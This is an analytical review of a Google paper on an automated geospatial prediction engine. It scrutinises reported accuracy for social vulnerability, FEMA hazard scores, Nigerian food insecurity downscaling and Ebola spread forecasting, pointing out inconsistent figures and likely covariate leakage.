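| Embeddings (the baseline) | 60.3% | 55.2% to 64.9% |
| Covariates and PDFM | 66.2% | 61.6% to 70.4% |

Ma and colleagues report the baseline inconsistently. Their abstract gives it as 58.6%, but elsewhere in the paper they give that figure as the score for PDFM alone. They also report 51.6% for the covariates in one place and 50.2% in another. The gain from combining the two kinds of input is thus either 5.9 or 7.6 points, and neither matches the 6.8 points in their list of contributions.

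Percentile ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an R² of 66.2% corresponds to a typical error of about 17 percentile points for a single county, and the baseline's 60.3% to about 18. A county that is truly at the 50th percentile could easily be predicted at the 33rd or the 67th, which is too imprecise for choosing between counties in the middle of the range.

The gain could be real even though the two confidence intervals overlap. Both models presumably made predictions for the same hidden counties, so a difficult selection of counties would have lowered both scores. Resampling the counties and calculating the difference between the models each time would settle the question, but Ma and colleagues don't report a confidence interval for the difference.

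Under the CDC's method, a model with the five ingredients could have scored close to 100% on the socioeconomic theme. The covariates averaged 50.2%, which suggests that the gate kept most of the ingredients out. This makes the county result more convincing than the health result, even though the gain is less than half as large. PDFM also has embeddings made for counties, so they did not have to be applied to smaller areas.

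It is still unclear which covariates passed the gate, because Ma and colleagues don't list them for this test. The gate's second rule, applied strictly, would exclude everything from the American Community Survey, since the whole index comes from that survey. If they included chronic disease rates from PLACES, the CDC's health estimates, those rates would have reintroduced some of the excluded information on poverty.

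The CDC already publishes the index for every county and census tract, so nobody needs the engine to predict it. Estimating vulnerability without a census would be more useful in countries that haven't had one for many years. Bell and colleagues offer some evidence that PDFM can work across countries. They trained models on seven European countries and predicted regional figures for France, reaching an R² of 52% for economic output per person, 78% for the death rate and 71% for the fertility rate. The best simple method of estimating from nearby regions scored 13%, 52% and 51%. But France and its neighbours have plenty of data and similar ways of life, while countries where censuses are rare differ much more from the US counties a model would be trained on.

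## How well does it predict natural-hazard risk scores?

The engine's other large test in the United States used the National Risk Index, in which FEMA ranks counties and census tracts by the damage it expects from natural hazards. Ma and colleagues had the engine predict 20 of the index's scores. Sixteen are for single hazards, such as hail or drought, and the other four are for social vulnerability, community resilience, expected annual loss and overall risk. A high R² here means the engine came close to FEMA's published scores. It doesn't show whether the engine could predict an actual tornado or flood.

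### How FEMA calculates a score

FEMA's *National Risk Index Technical Documentation* (2023) gives two formulas:

risk = expected annual loss × community risk factor

expected annual loss = exposure × events per year × share of value lost per event

In FEMA's example for hail, a county has buildings worth $28.21 billion and 3.9 hail events a year, each of which destroys about 0.003% of the buildings' value. Building losses therefore come to about $3.47 million a year. Deaths and injuries add $185,600, with FEMA valuing each death, or every ten injuries, at $11.6 million. Farm losses add $968, for a total of about $3.66 million.

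The community risk factor adjusts this total for the people who live there. FEMA divides a place's social vulnerability by its resilience and converts the result to a number between 0.5 and 2, most commonly near 1. The same expected loss of $3.66 million could therefore become a risk of $1.8 million in one place and $7.3 million in another. Finally, FEMA ranks all the tracts and gives each a percentile score from 0 to 100. So a tract's hail score depends on its buildings and residents as well as on hail.

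For most hazards, the number of events per year comes from records of past events. FEMA counts hail, tornadoes, strong winds, hurricanes and ice storms in squares 49 kilometres across, because a storm that hit one tract could easily have hit the next. Tracts in the same square get the same count. For avalanches and river floods, FEMA calculates one frequency for each county. It also uses a single resilience score for each county, based on 49 indicators, and assigns that score to every tract in the county.

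FEMA intends the index for broad national comparisons and advises users to use local data instead where they have them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the index in September 2026. GAO's *Disaster Risk* (2026) notes that FEMA's documentation rules out using the index to predict future outcomes. GAO also found that FEMA had not consistently tested how much its choices of data and method affect the scores. FEMA's parent department rejected a recommendation to run such tests when making major changes, saying it had no updates planned. Some state officials told GAO that the national data misrepresent sparsely populated areas. Even a model that predicted the scores perfectly would reproduce these problems.

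### The results

The baseline is the set of hand-built models that Bell and colleagues made from PDFM and AlphaEarth embeddings. Ma and colleagues tried the engine in two stages. It first chose among the two sets of embeddings and a fixed group of Data Commons covariates, separately for each target. They then let it search for more data. These are the average R² scores:

| Category | Targets | Hand-built models | Engine, existing inputs | Engine, with data search |
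|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and composite | 4 | 61.1% | 66.9% | 69.4% |
| Weather and climate | 10 | 64.6% | 64.3% | 68.3% |
| Geological and water-related | 6 | 51.1% | 51.7% | 56.2% |
| All | 20 | 59.9% | 61.1% | 64.9% |

The first stage raised the overall average by only 1.2 points, and about four fifths of that gain came from one target, social vulnerability. Excluding that target, the average would have risen from 60.5% to 60.7%. The engine used covariates only for avalanches and the four socioeconomic targets. For the other 15, it used embeddings alone, as the hand-built models did, and averaged 62.3%, compared with 62.6% for the hand-built models. Its automatic search for a better model therefore didn't help on those targets.

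The data search added another 3.8 points on average, but the effect varied enormously between targets:

| Target | Hand-built models | Engine, existing inputs | Engine, with data search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avalanche | 14.7% | 18.7% | 68.8% |
| Hail | 59.5% | 59.8% | 86.6% |
| Drought | 67.0% | 68.7% | 87.1% |
| Tornado | 75.4% | 75.4% | 91.7% |
| Social vulnerability | 48.2% | 67.6% | 67.7% |
| River flooding | 29.3% | 29.4% | 31.4% |
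| Resilience | 74.0% | 73.6% | 72.6% |
| Heat wave | 63.4% | 63.5% | 59.6% |
| Strong wind | 73.4% | 72.7% | 68.9% |
| Hurricane | 82.7% | 81.2% | 77.3% |
| Earthquake | 86.1% | 86.1% | 79.9% |

For overall risk, which isn't in this table, the full engine scored 67.5% and the hand-built model 59.8%. Those scores mean the engine is typically off by about 16 percentile points and the hand-built model by about 18.

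The engine's final scores for the five targets at the bottom of the table were below those of the hand-built models. This is odd, because the engine was supposed to pick the best inputs for each target and could have kept the embeddings alone, which would have kept its earthquake score at 86.1%. Choosing inputs on a validation set can easily lower the test score by a point or so, but six points is a lot in a test with thousands of tracts. Perhaps the validation scores were misleading or the two stages used different test sets.

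### Was the social vulnerability score leaked?

Prediction of social vulnerability improved from 48.2% to 67.6%, which Ma and colleagues highlight as a standout gain. They attribute it to the engine's feature selection and covariate discovery. But the data search added almost nothing for this target, so almost all of the gain came from the fixed group of 18 covariates in the first stage.

In the 2023 edition, FEMA's social vulnerability score is the CDC's Social Vulnerability Index, which combines 16 census measures. At least five have a close match among the engine's covariates:

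| Ingredient of the score | Engine's covariate |
|---|---|
| People below 150% of the poverty line | People below the poverty line |
| People aged 65 and older | Households headed by someone aged 65 or older |
| Single-parent households | Single-mother households |
| English language proficiency | Households with limited English |
| Households without a vehicle | Households without a vehicle |

The engine also had six income brackets and the number of households on food stamps, both closely related to poverty. The Feature Gate should have rejected most of these covariates because they were ingredients of the score or close substitutes for them. The list of covariates for this test is public, and it clearly shows that the gate failed. The list for the health test is missing, which left some doubt about whether the gate had failed there too.

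In the 2023 edition, 791 tracts had no social vulnerability score, so FEMA filled them in with values from neighbouring tracts, the surrounding county or the national average. In 524 of those tracts, the score was missing because there were no census survey estimates, so most of the engine's covariates would have been missing too. To predict vulnerability in those tracts, the engine would have had to rely on embeddings, with which the hand-built model scored 48.2%.

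Switching to the current index would not solve the problem. In December 2025, FEMA replaced the CDC's measure of social vulnerability with the Census Bureau's Community Resilience Estimates. The Census Bureau (2026) bases these on ten survey topics, including poverty, age, communication barriers, vehicle access and broadband. The engine's covariates overlap with all five, with households lacking internet access corresponding to broadband.

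### Storm records as covariates

Some of the predictors may overlap with the data used to calculate the hazard scores. FEMA calculates expected loss by multiplying three quantities, one of which is the number of past events. The data search found covariates that include thunderstorm, high-wind and lightning records from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), as well as the tracks of past tropical cyclones. FEMA also uses NOAA as a source for hazard records.

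Using lightning records to predict the lightning score would give the model part of the answer. The Feature Gate bans components of the target, so it should exclude these records, at least where FEMA used them to calculate its frequencies. FEMA gives no lightning score for Alaska or Hawaii because its source data don't cover them, so a model that depended on those data couldn't predict scores for those states.

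It is harder to tell whether this happened than it was for social vulnerability. Ma and colleagues list the lightning records under winter weather, where they would be a strange choice but much less of a leak. For hail, they list cloud cover, vegetation, surface temperature and distance to large bodies of water. These look like legitimate covariates, and the 27-point gain for hail is impressive if the list is right, but there are good reasons to doubt the list.

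### Covariates in the wrong rows

Many of the listed covariates would make more sense for a different hazard:

| Target | Some of the covariates listed | Better match |
|---|---|---|
| Coastal flooding | Distance to fault lines | Earthquake |
| Earthquake | Minimum temperature, days below freezing | Cold wave |
| Hurricane | Vegetation that could burn | Wildfire |
| Lightning | Drought indices | Drought |
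| Drought | Frequency of high winds | Strong wind |
| Avalanche | Probability of severe hail | Hail |

The strange covariates in the table are much more likely to come from a mix-up in preparing the list than from their usefulness for prediction. Distance to a fault line might help predict coastal flooding by indicating that a tract is in California, but the table has too many of these swaps for that kind of explanation to be convincing.

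The mix-up probably affected the covariates more than the scores. River flooding, for example, is listed with cyclone tracks, which suit hurricanes, but its score of 31.4% is close to the hand-built model's 29.3% for river flooding and far from the 82.7% for hurricanes.

Some descriptions are also too vague to identify any data. The entry for coastal flooding includes "AlphaEarth seismic geodynamics embeddings", but AlphaEarth has no separate embeddings for earthquakes. An outside researcher could not rebuild the models from this list or tell which ones used storm records.

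### The averages don't match

The individual scores also fail to produce the reported average. Adding up the 20 scores for the full engine and dividing by 20 gives 70.2%, not 64.9%:

| Category | Average of the listed scores | Reported average |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and composite | 69.4% | 69.4% |
| Weather and climate | 74.2% | 68.3% |
| Geological and water-related | 63.9% | 56.2% |
| All | 70.2% | 64.9% |

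The same calculation reproduces the reported averages for the hand-built models and for the engine's first stage to within about 0.1 points. The 64.9% is also the correct average of the three reported category figures, weighted by number of targets, so the error must be in the individual scores or the category averages. Swapping scores between rows could not cause it, because the total over all 20 targets would stay the same. The summary and the detailed tables may come from different runs of the engine.

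The avalanche score alone could account for the whole difference in the geological category. If the other five scores are right, an average of 56.2% requires an avalanche score of about 23%, not 68.8%. That would be a modest improvement on the 18.7% from the first stage.

The confidence intervals support the same conclusion. In the first stage, the interval for avalanches ran from 6% to 29%, by far the widest of any target. With the data search, it runs from 67.7% to 69.9%. Such a large drop in uncertainty is surprising, because better covariates can raise a score but can't add more avalanche areas to the test. The reported interval for the category average is 3.7 points wide, but based on the six individual intervals, it should be no wider than about 2.7 points, even if all six errors were perfectly correlated. The category average therefore seems to include at least one score that is much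 less certain than those in the detailed table.

Several of the ten scores would probably have to change to explain the difference in the weather category. If only one were wrong, it would have to be 59 points too high. For hail, that would mean a true score of 27%, far below the hand-built model's score.

The detailed tables contain another labelling error. For 14 of the 20 targets, the column for the engine's first-stage scores repeats those of the hand-built models. This matters little because the two sets of scores are so similar. Ma and colleagues also report 20 targets in some places and 21 in another, and say the risk scores are for counties in one passage and for census tracts elsewhere.

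The discrepancy between the tables doesn't show that the engine's true average is 70.2%, or that the reported improvement is false. The more cautious figure, 64.9%, is still five points above the baseline. But the large gains for individual hazards are much less certain, because the obvious way to reconcile the tables is for some of those hazards to have lower scores. The avalanche result in particular should not be used as evidence until Google explains the difference.

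### Which tracts did the researchers hide?

Ma and colleagues say they hid a random fifth of the tracts, as in the health test. That would make some of FEMA's scores very easy to predict. FEMA scores resilience by county, so a hidden tract would usually have exactly the same resilience score as many training tracts. A model that could identify the county from a tract's embeddings should get close to 100%.

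The engine scored 73.6% on resilience in the first stage, almost the same as the 74.0% that Bell and colleagues reached with whole counties hidden. Several other pairs of scores are nearly identical, including 75.42% and 75.43% for tornadoes. Such close agreement would be very unlikely if the two teams had split the data differently. Google's researchers may well have reused the earlier county split, at least in the first stage, and described it wrongly. If so, the test was harder than they say, which makes the engine's results more credible.

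Hiding a whole county still leaves some information about its storms in the training data. FEMA made its squares about the size of an average county, but their edges don't follow county lines, so a hidden county usually shares squares with its neighbours. If a model can tell where a tract is, it can partly infer the tract's storm count from others nearby. The data search supplied elevation, distance to the coast and, for some targets, coordinates, which all help locate a tract. This could have contributed to the gains for hail and tornadoes, although strong wind uses the same squares and its score fell. Hiding whole states, or at least blocks several squares wide, would show how much of the improvement remains when a model can't use storm counts from nearby tracts.

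## Can it estimate small areas from data on large ones?

In the US health and hazard tests, the engine learned from some census tracts and predicted others. Downscaling is harder because the engine has to estimate small areas after learning only from large ones.

Aid agencies need such estimates because the figure for a state can hide the places where hunger is worst. CILSS (2025), a West African intergovernmental body that monitors drought and food supplies, projected that 34.7 million people across 27 Nigerian states and the capital territory would be in a food crisis or worse between June and August 2026. According to World Food Program USA's *Northern Nigeria hunger crisis hits decade high*, more than 10,000 people in the north-eastern state of Borno face catastrophic hunger, but they are a small share of the state's food-insecure population, and an average for Borno doesn't show where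 they live.

### Patterns between states can reverse inside them

Here is an invented country with three states, one above the other on the map. Each has three districts with equal populations. The first number in each cell is a greenness score from satellite images, and the second is the percentage of households short of food.

| State | West | Middle | East | State average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
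| North | 10, 45% | 20, 50% | 30, 55% | 20, 50% |
| Centre | 30, 25% | 40, 30% | 50, 35% | 40, 30% |
| South | 50, 5% | 60, 10% | 70, 15% | 60, 10% |
| Column average | 30, 25% | 40, 30% | 50, 35% | |

Greener states have less hunger, and the formula

hunger = 70 − greenness

fits the three state averages perfectly, with an R² of 100%. But inside each state the pattern runs the other way. The western districts are towns with few trees and plenty of shops, while the greenest districts are remote farming areas. The formula predicts 60% for the north-western district, where the true figure is 45%, and 40% for the north-eastern one, where it is 55%. It puts the districts of every state in exactly the wrong order.

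Even so, the formula's average error over the nine districts is 10 points, lower than the 14.4 points from predicting the national average of 30% everywhere. It does better because it separates hungry states from well-fed ones. Giving each district its own state's average would cut the average error to 3.3 points.

The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a relation between groups also holds within them. The best-known demonstration is Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which examined illiteracy in the 1930 US census. Immigrants were more likely to be illiterate than people born in the country, so the correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy among individuals was 0.118. But states with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy, so the correlation across states was −0.526. It strengthened to −0.619 when Robinson grouped the states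 into nine regions.

Boundaries matter as well as size. Suppose the government of the invented country abolishes the three states and makes each column of the table into a new one. The bottom row now gives the state averages, and greener states have more hunger. The formula

hunger = 10 + greenness ÷ 2

fits them perfectly. Applied to the districts, it has an average error of 20 points, which is worse than predicting 30% everywhere. No household has moved or eaten any differently. Geographers call this the modifiable areal unit problem, a name that Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, traces to work by Openshaw and Taylor in 1979.

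Ma and colleagues say their downscaling approach overcomes the ecological fallacy, but they mean a narrower problem, in which a single figure for a region gives an uninhabited forest the same priority as a busy transport hub. The engine avoids this by using separate covariates for each small area. It still has to apply a pattern it learned from large areas, and that caused the error in the invented country.

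### The Nigerian test

The target in Nigeria was the percentage of households with insufficient food consumption. The World Food Programme (WFP) asks households how often they ate different kinds of food over the previous seven days and combines the answers into a Food Consumption Score, which gives more weight to more nutritious foods. As *Forecasting trends in food security with real time data* (2023) explains, the score places each household in a poor, borderline or acceptable group. Households in the poor and borderline groups have insufficient food consumption.

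WFP provided anonymised household data from surveys between August 2022 and December 2025. The surveys are representative of whole states but not of Nigeria's 774 local government areas, the level at which aid agencies would like to direct help. Google's researchers therefore trained the engine on monthly figures for 30 states over 40 months and had it estimate figures for 581 local areas.

Their request also asked for a second measure, which covers how households cope when they can't get enough food. Ma and colleagues report no results for it. For the first measure, they report these scores:

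| Inputs | R² | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Month and year (the baseline) | 31.5% | 19.0% to 39.3% |
| Month, year and night lights | 49.8% | 39.8% to 57.9% |
| Month, year and vegetation | 60.1% | 40.3% to 72.8% |
| Month, year, night lights and vegetation (the engine's choice) | 66.1% | 55.9% to 72.8% |

Ma and colleagues calculated both the 31.5% and the 66.1% from state survey results. They hid one state at a time, trained on the others and predicted the hidden one. Pasumarthi and Shetty present the rise as a doubling of accuracy in downscaling from states to local areas, but by the engine's own definitions the test measures gap-filling at one scale. Although it is a respectable test of that, and stricter than a random split, it can't show whether the engine can distinguish between local areas within a state.

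The doubling also depends on a very weak baseline. Ma and colleagues call it "Macro-Covariates + Interpolation", but its only inputs are the month and the year. These are the same for Borno and Lagos, so the baseline predicts practically the same figure for every state each month. Its 31.5% comes from the seasons and from nationwide changes over the years. Almost any input with useful information about differences between states should improve on that. A fairer baseline would estimate a hidden state from surveyed states nearby, which is what interpolation usually means.

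Adding vegetation to the baseline accounts for 28.6 of the 34.6 points gained. Northern Nigeria is much drier than the south, so vegetation may help partly by indicating roughly where a state is. Adding night lights raises the score by another 6 points. That gain may be real, but it is small compared with the interval for vegetation alone, which runs from 40.3% to 72.8%, and Ma and colleagues give no interval for the difference. The engine also selected this combination because it had the highest R² of those it tried. If the 66.1% is the same score it used for that selection, chance probably raised it somewhat.

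### What happened to food prices?

Pasumarthi and Shetty credit the result to "localized market shocks, food price anomalies, and microclimate indicators". The discussion in the technical paper mentions price anomalies and news sentiment, but its list of selected data contains only the month and year, night lights and four measures of vegetation. Ma and colleagues say that adding further signals made the predictions worse.

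So the engine considered food prices but left them out. Some of the vegetation data could count as microclimate indicators, since one measure compares each month's greenness with the long-term average for that month and could reveal a drought, but nothing on the list measures a market shock. Prices may still matter for hunger, because the month and year already capture much of the effect when food becomes more expensive across the whole country at once.

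The final list has no PDFM or AlphaEarth embeddings either, although the engine had both available. Leaving them out was probably wise with only 30 states to learn from, but it contradicts Ma and colleagues' general conclusion that embeddings and covariates work best together on every benchmark. The engine had also gathered WFP's food insecurity metrics as possible covariates. The Feature Gate should reject these because the target also comes from WFP surveys, and they are absent from the final list.

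### The check on local areas

To test the local estimates, the researchers needed a figure for each area, but the surveys had too few responses in each area to provide one directly. They used multilevel regression and poststratification, the method behind the CDC's health estimates for census tracts. *Model validation for aggregate inferences in out-of-sample prediction* (2023) describes the method as "model-predict-aggregate". Here, the researchers predicted a rate of hunger for each kind of household, then averaged the rates over the households in each area.

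The multilevel part deals with areas where surveyors interviewed few people. Suppose 30% of all households surveyed are short of food, and two local areas each have a rate of 60% among the households interviewed. In one area that means 3 households out of 5, and in the other 30 out of 50. The model pulls both towards the overall rate, as if each area had ten extra interviews with average results:

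- Area with 5 interviews: (3 + 3) ÷ (5 + 10) = 40%
- Area with 50 interviews: (30 + 3) ÷ (50 + 10) = 55%

The number of extra interviews, and so the strength of the pull towards the overall rate, depends on how much results vary within areas compared with between them, as *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2020) shows. An area with no interviews of its own gets the overall rate. *Synthetic Area Weighting for Measuring Public Opinion in Small Areas* (2021) describes more elaborate versions, which pull each area towards what its other characteristics would predict.

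The researchers withheld these local estimates during training. The engine's average error against them was 10.0 percentage points, compared with 13.6 for the baseline. This is the only published result for Nigeria's local areas.

The average error fell by 26%. The R² scores for states imply that the typical error there fell by about 30%, so most of the improvement carried over to the smaller scale. An error of 10 points is still large in practice. WFP classes a rate of 20% to 30% as moderately high and 30% to 40% as high, so a typical error could move an area up or down a whole class.

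More seriously, the improvement could come entirely from differences between states. The baseline gives every local area in Nigeria much the same figure in a given month, so a model that separates hungry states from better-fed ones will beat it even if it can't tell which parts of a state are hungriest. In the invented country, a formula that ranked every state's districts backwards still cut the average error from 14.4 points to 10. There is no sign that the engine ranked areas backwards, but the published figures don't rule it out.

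Two more numbers would help a great deal. One is the correlation between predictions and local estimates within each state, which Agarwal and colleagues reported for PDFM in US counties. The other is the average error from giving every local area its state's survey result. An agency can already do this without a model in surveyed states, so the engine would be useful there only if its error were lower.

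The local estimates are also uncertain. Pulling estimates for thinly surveyed areas towards an average can hide pockets of extreme hunger, and if the engine misses those pockets too, it would look more accurate than it is. Random errors in the estimates, however, would make it look less accurate. Ma and colleagues don't list the inputs to the statistical model. If those inputs included night lights or vegetation, the engine would partly be reproducing another model's formula, as in the CDC health test. The averaging step also needs good counts of each kind of household, but Nigeria's local population figures are projections from an old census.

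### How else can analysts fill gaps in hunger surveys?

WFP's HungerMap, a public website that tracks food security, has for years shown predictions of hunger in places where surveys are missing. WFP developed its models from about 15 years of surveys in 78 countries. The models accounted for 81% of the variation in insufficient food consumption in the most recent two months of data with each area's previous survey result as an input, and 74% without it. Both scores are higher than the engine's 66.1%, but they cover many countries, which makes high scores easier to reach. National income and undernourishment figures, which are the same for every region of a country, accounted for up to 66% on their own.

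A much closer comparison appeared in the same month as the engine. Kopp, Ishida and colleagues (2026), in *Filling survey gaps in food security monitoring*, predicted the same WFP measure for whole Nigerian states that they had hidden from their models. They used weekly data from 25 states between October 2022 and December 2023, and hid about a fifth of the states at a time. Their main model is a Gaussian process, which assumes that places and weeks close to each other have similar levels of hunger and learns from the data how quickly the similarity fades. They compared it with several others, including XGBoost, the type of model WFP uses for HungerMap:

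| Model | Average error | How often its 95% range held the survey result |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process with covariates | 4.2 points | 99.4% |
| Bayesian ridge regression | 4.5 points | 70.3% |
| XGBoost | 5.0 points | 25.2% |
| Neural network | 5.6 points | 74.5% |
| Gaussian process, location and time only | 6.9 points | 100% |

The 4.2 points and the engine's 10.0 can't be fairly compared, because the first is for states and the second is for local areas, which vary more. The engine's state-level test would be comparable if both methods predicted the same hidden states in the same months, but Ma and colleagues give no average error for states. So although the engine beat a far simpler baseline, there is no good evidence on whether it beats the method WFP already has.

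Kopp and colleagues do lend some support to the engine's choice of data. When they fitted their model to all 25 states, insufficient food consumption was less common in greener areas, and vegetation was the only kind of covariate with a clear effect apart from a general upward trend over time. They warn that many covariates follow the same geographical pattern as hunger, which makes their effects hard to separate.

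The right-hand column of the table matters for anyone deciding where to send food. A 95% range should contain the true figure about 95 times in 100. XGBoost's ranges averaged less than 4 points wide and usually missed the true figure. The Gaussian process's ranges almost always contained it, but they averaged 34 points wide, so an estimate of 35% might mean anything from 18% to 52%. Google's published map gives each local area a single colour, and Ma and colleagues report no ranges for individual areas. Ranges for local areas should presumably be at least as wide as those for states, because local areas are harder to predict.

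That map covers all 774 local areas, including those in states that WFP didn't survey. Kopp and colleagues point out that WFP didn't choose at random which states to survey. It had given the unsurveyed states lower priority because conditions there seemed stable, so a model may do worse in them than it did in surveyed states that were hidden from it.

Researchers can check local predictions against direct observations. The University of Illinois' *How machine learning can improve food insecurity predictions* describes a study of Malawi, Tanzania and Uganda in which researchers trained three models on two years of data and compared their predictions for a third year with outcomes in villages. A similar survey of even a few dozen randomly chosen local areas in Nigeria would be more useful than a comparison with modelled estimates for 581.

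### From US counties to postal codes

Ma and colleagues also tested downscaling in the United States, where figures for small areas already exist. They trained the engine on the Social Vulnerability Index for about 3,000 counties and predicted it for about 33,000 postal-code areas. (One passage says the test used 84,000 census tracts, but the results are labelled as postal codes.) These are the average scores over the five parts of the index:

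| Inputs | Mean R² | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates and state (the baseline) | 11.0% | 10.0% to 12.3% |
| Covariates | 25.6% | 24.3% to 26.9% |
| PDFM | 36.9% | 36.0% to 37.9% |
| Covariates and PDFM | 37.6% | 36.7% to 38.6% |

This is better evidence about downscaling than the Nigerian test, because the R² is for the small areas themselves. The baseline is also more reasonable, since it includes each area's location. Nearly all the accuracy comes from PDFM, and adding covariates to it gains only 0.7 points. PDFM probably leads partly because Google makes its embeddings for both counties and postal codes.

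The engine is less accurate when it moves to smaller areas. It scored 37.6% here, compared with 66.2% on the same index when it used covariates and PDFM to fill gaps between counties. If the index values are spread evenly, as percentile ranks normally are, its typical error for the smaller areas is about 23 percentile points, compared with 27 for the baseline.

Some of the loss may come from the index rather than the engine. A county's score is its rank among counties, while a postal code's is presumably its rank among postal codes. Small areas differ from each other more than large ones do, so a poverty rate that puts a county in the top tenth might put a postal code only in the top fifth. A model that has learned the county ranking would be wrong about the postal code's score even if it had the exact poverty rate. Downscaling the poverty rate itself would avoid this.

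### When satellite embeddings made things worse

Ma and colleagues report that adding AlphaEarth to the covariates and PDFM lowered R² in this test from 52.0% to 40.1%. But their table gives 37.6% for covariates and PDFM without AlphaEarth, and even its best score is below 40.1%. The reported figures may come from an earlier run, or from only one of the index's five parts. A loss is plausible, but its size is unknown until Google explains the figures.

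Ma and colleagues suggest that fine satellite detail adds noise, or causes the model to learn chance correlations that don't hold at small scales. Averaging may also contribute. A county's AlphaEarth numbers combine its towns, farms and forests, while a postal code may contain only housing, and the training data would not have included areas like that.

Ma and colleagues propose that future versions choose inputs with the size of the target areas in mind. That will be difficult to automate. The researchers could detect the loss because they had the true scores for postal codes. Someone who needs downscaling has results only for large areas, so the engine must choose inputs by how well they predict those results. An input that helps predict differences between counties can pass that check and still make the local estimates worse. A few dozen known local results would be enough to catch a loss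 of 12 points only if they were spread widely and the engine kept them out of training. The researchers describe no step in which the engine prompts the user for any.

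## Did it foresee where Ebola would spread?

The Ebola test is the only published test where the engine had to predict events after its training data ended. It covers an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, one of the viruses that cause Ebola disease, in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). Scientists first identified this virus during an outbreak in Uganda in 2007 and 2008. Past outbreaks generally killed 30% to 50% of patients, according to *Donor dependency and pandemic readiness*. The approved Ebola vaccine, Ervebo, works against a different virus.

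*The 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* reports that the probable first case was a volunteer health worker in Bunia, Ituri province, who fell ill on 24 April 2026. On 5 May the World Health Organization (WHO) heard of unexplained deaths in nearby Mongbwalu, where four health workers had died within four days. The test available in Bunia came back negative because it detects only the Zaire species of the virus. INRB, the national biomedical institute, then ran a broader test in Kinshasa and confirmed Bundibugyo virus on 14 May. The health ministry declared an outbreak the next day, after the virus had spread undetected for several weeks.

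The figures below for the DRC come from Epistorm (2026), a modelling group led by Northeastern University, for 13 June, from *Donor dependency and pandemic readiness* for 24 June, and from two editions of WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) for the later dates:

| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases | Deaths | Health zones affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 June | 782 | 181 | 31 |
| 24 June | 1,000 | 254 | 33 |
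| 26 August | 5,794 | 2,786 | 60 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 6,209 | 69 |

By late August the outbreak was already the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record by confirmed cases, according to ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026). Uganda had 20 cases, and its part of the outbreak ended on 27 August. In the DRC, 44 of the 69 affected zones still had active transmission on 2 December. WHO reports that health workers had been following up 79% to 84% of patients' contacts each week, short of the 95% target, partly because of insecurity and poor transport.

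### Why the next zone matters

The DRC's health ministry divides the country into 519 health zones. If officials know which zone is likely to have cases next, they can send testing equipment, prepare clinics and talk to local people before the first patient arrives. Early preparation matters more than usual because Bundibugyo virus has no licensed vaccine or treatment. In Gavi's *Could mobile phone data help predict where Ebola will spread next?*, Pierre Akilimali of the national public health institute says "anticipation is the one countermeasure that can be applied before the virus arrives".

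The negative result in Bunia shows how a warning could help, because a clinic that expects Bundibugyo virus can ask for a test that detects it.

### The forecast INRB already had

Ma and colleagues compare the engine with a forecast by INRB, the University of Oxford and other partners, which Mbulayi and colleagues (2026) published in *The Lancet Infectious Diseases*. That forecast estimates how much infection travellers are likely to bring into each zone.

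The calculation starts with recent cases, but the latest counts are always too low because reports arrive late. Correcting for this delay is nowcasting in its original sense. If zone A has reported 30 cases for the past week, and counts at this stage are usually 75% of the final total, the corrected figure is 30 ÷ 0.75 = 40.

Older cases count too, since a person who catches Ebola usually infects others a week or more later. The time from one infection to the next is the generation time, and the researchers tried averages of 12.0, 15.3 and 18.0 days. An invented example could give cases from the past week a weight of 0.2, those from the week before 0.5, and those from the week before that 0.3:

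| Zone | Past week | Week before | Week before that | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 20 | 10 | 8 + 10 + 3 = 21 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 40 | 2 + 10 + 12 = 24 |

Zone B had a quarter as many new cases as Zone A in the past week, but its total is slightly higher because more of its cases are at the stage when they lead to new ones.

The last ingredient is a mobility matrix, a table of how much people move between each pair of zones. Write Λᵢ for the weighted total in zone i and Wᵢⱼ for the share of its people who travel to zone j. The importation pressure on zone j is then

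Pⱼ = Σ Wᵢⱼ Λᵢ,

added up over all infected zones i. If 2% of people from A and 0.5% of people from B travel to zone C, the pressure on C is 0.02 × 21 + 0.005 × 24 = 0.54. If the shares for zone D are 0.5% and 1%, its pressure is about 0.35, so C is the likelier of the two to have cases next.

The mobility figures come partly from Flowminder, a foundation that analyses anonymised mobile-phone records. Its data covered movements out of Bunia, Mongbwalu and Rwampara, the three zones at the centre of the early outbreak. For other pairs of zones, the researchers used road travel times and two standard formulas. In a gravity model, more people travel between large, close places than between small, distant ones. A radiation model also includes the number of people living in between, since a traveller may find what they need without going further.

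A Bayesian statistical model combines the pressure with facts such as population and poverty to estimate each zone's chance of having its first cases within one or two weeks. For planning, the researchers multiply that chance by a score for how poor the zone is and how far its people live from a clinic. The resulting priority list puts some zones above others that have a higher chance of infection.

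Onesime Mbulayi of INRB, the first author of the *Lancet* paper, and Ciara Judge of Oxford also co-wrote Google's paper. Their involvement makes it less likely that Google misunderstood the baseline, which was a problem in the health test. But it also means the comparison isn't independent of either side.

### Fifteen of eighteen zones

The request for this test lists three training dates, 18 May, 25 May and 1 June, and five weekly test dates from 8 June to 6 July. On each test date, the engine ranked the zones that had no cases yet by how likely they were to get some within a week. Ma and colleagues describe adding past weeks to the training data as the test proceeded, so the engine could train on seven earlier dates for the last forecast.

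Over the five weeks, 18 zones became newly infected. The score is Recall@10, the share of these that were in that week's top ten:

| Inputs | Zones caught | Recall@10 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| INRB's forecast | Not given | About 73% | Not given |
| INRB's signals and geospatial covariates | 14 of 18 | 77.8% | 54.8% to 91.0% |
| INRB's signals and the engine's full data selection, including PDFM | 15 of 18 | 83.3% | 60.8% to 94.2% |

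Fifteen out of 18 is a good result. Roughly 490 zones still had no confirmed cases in mid-June, so ten zones picked at random each week would probably have included none of the 18.

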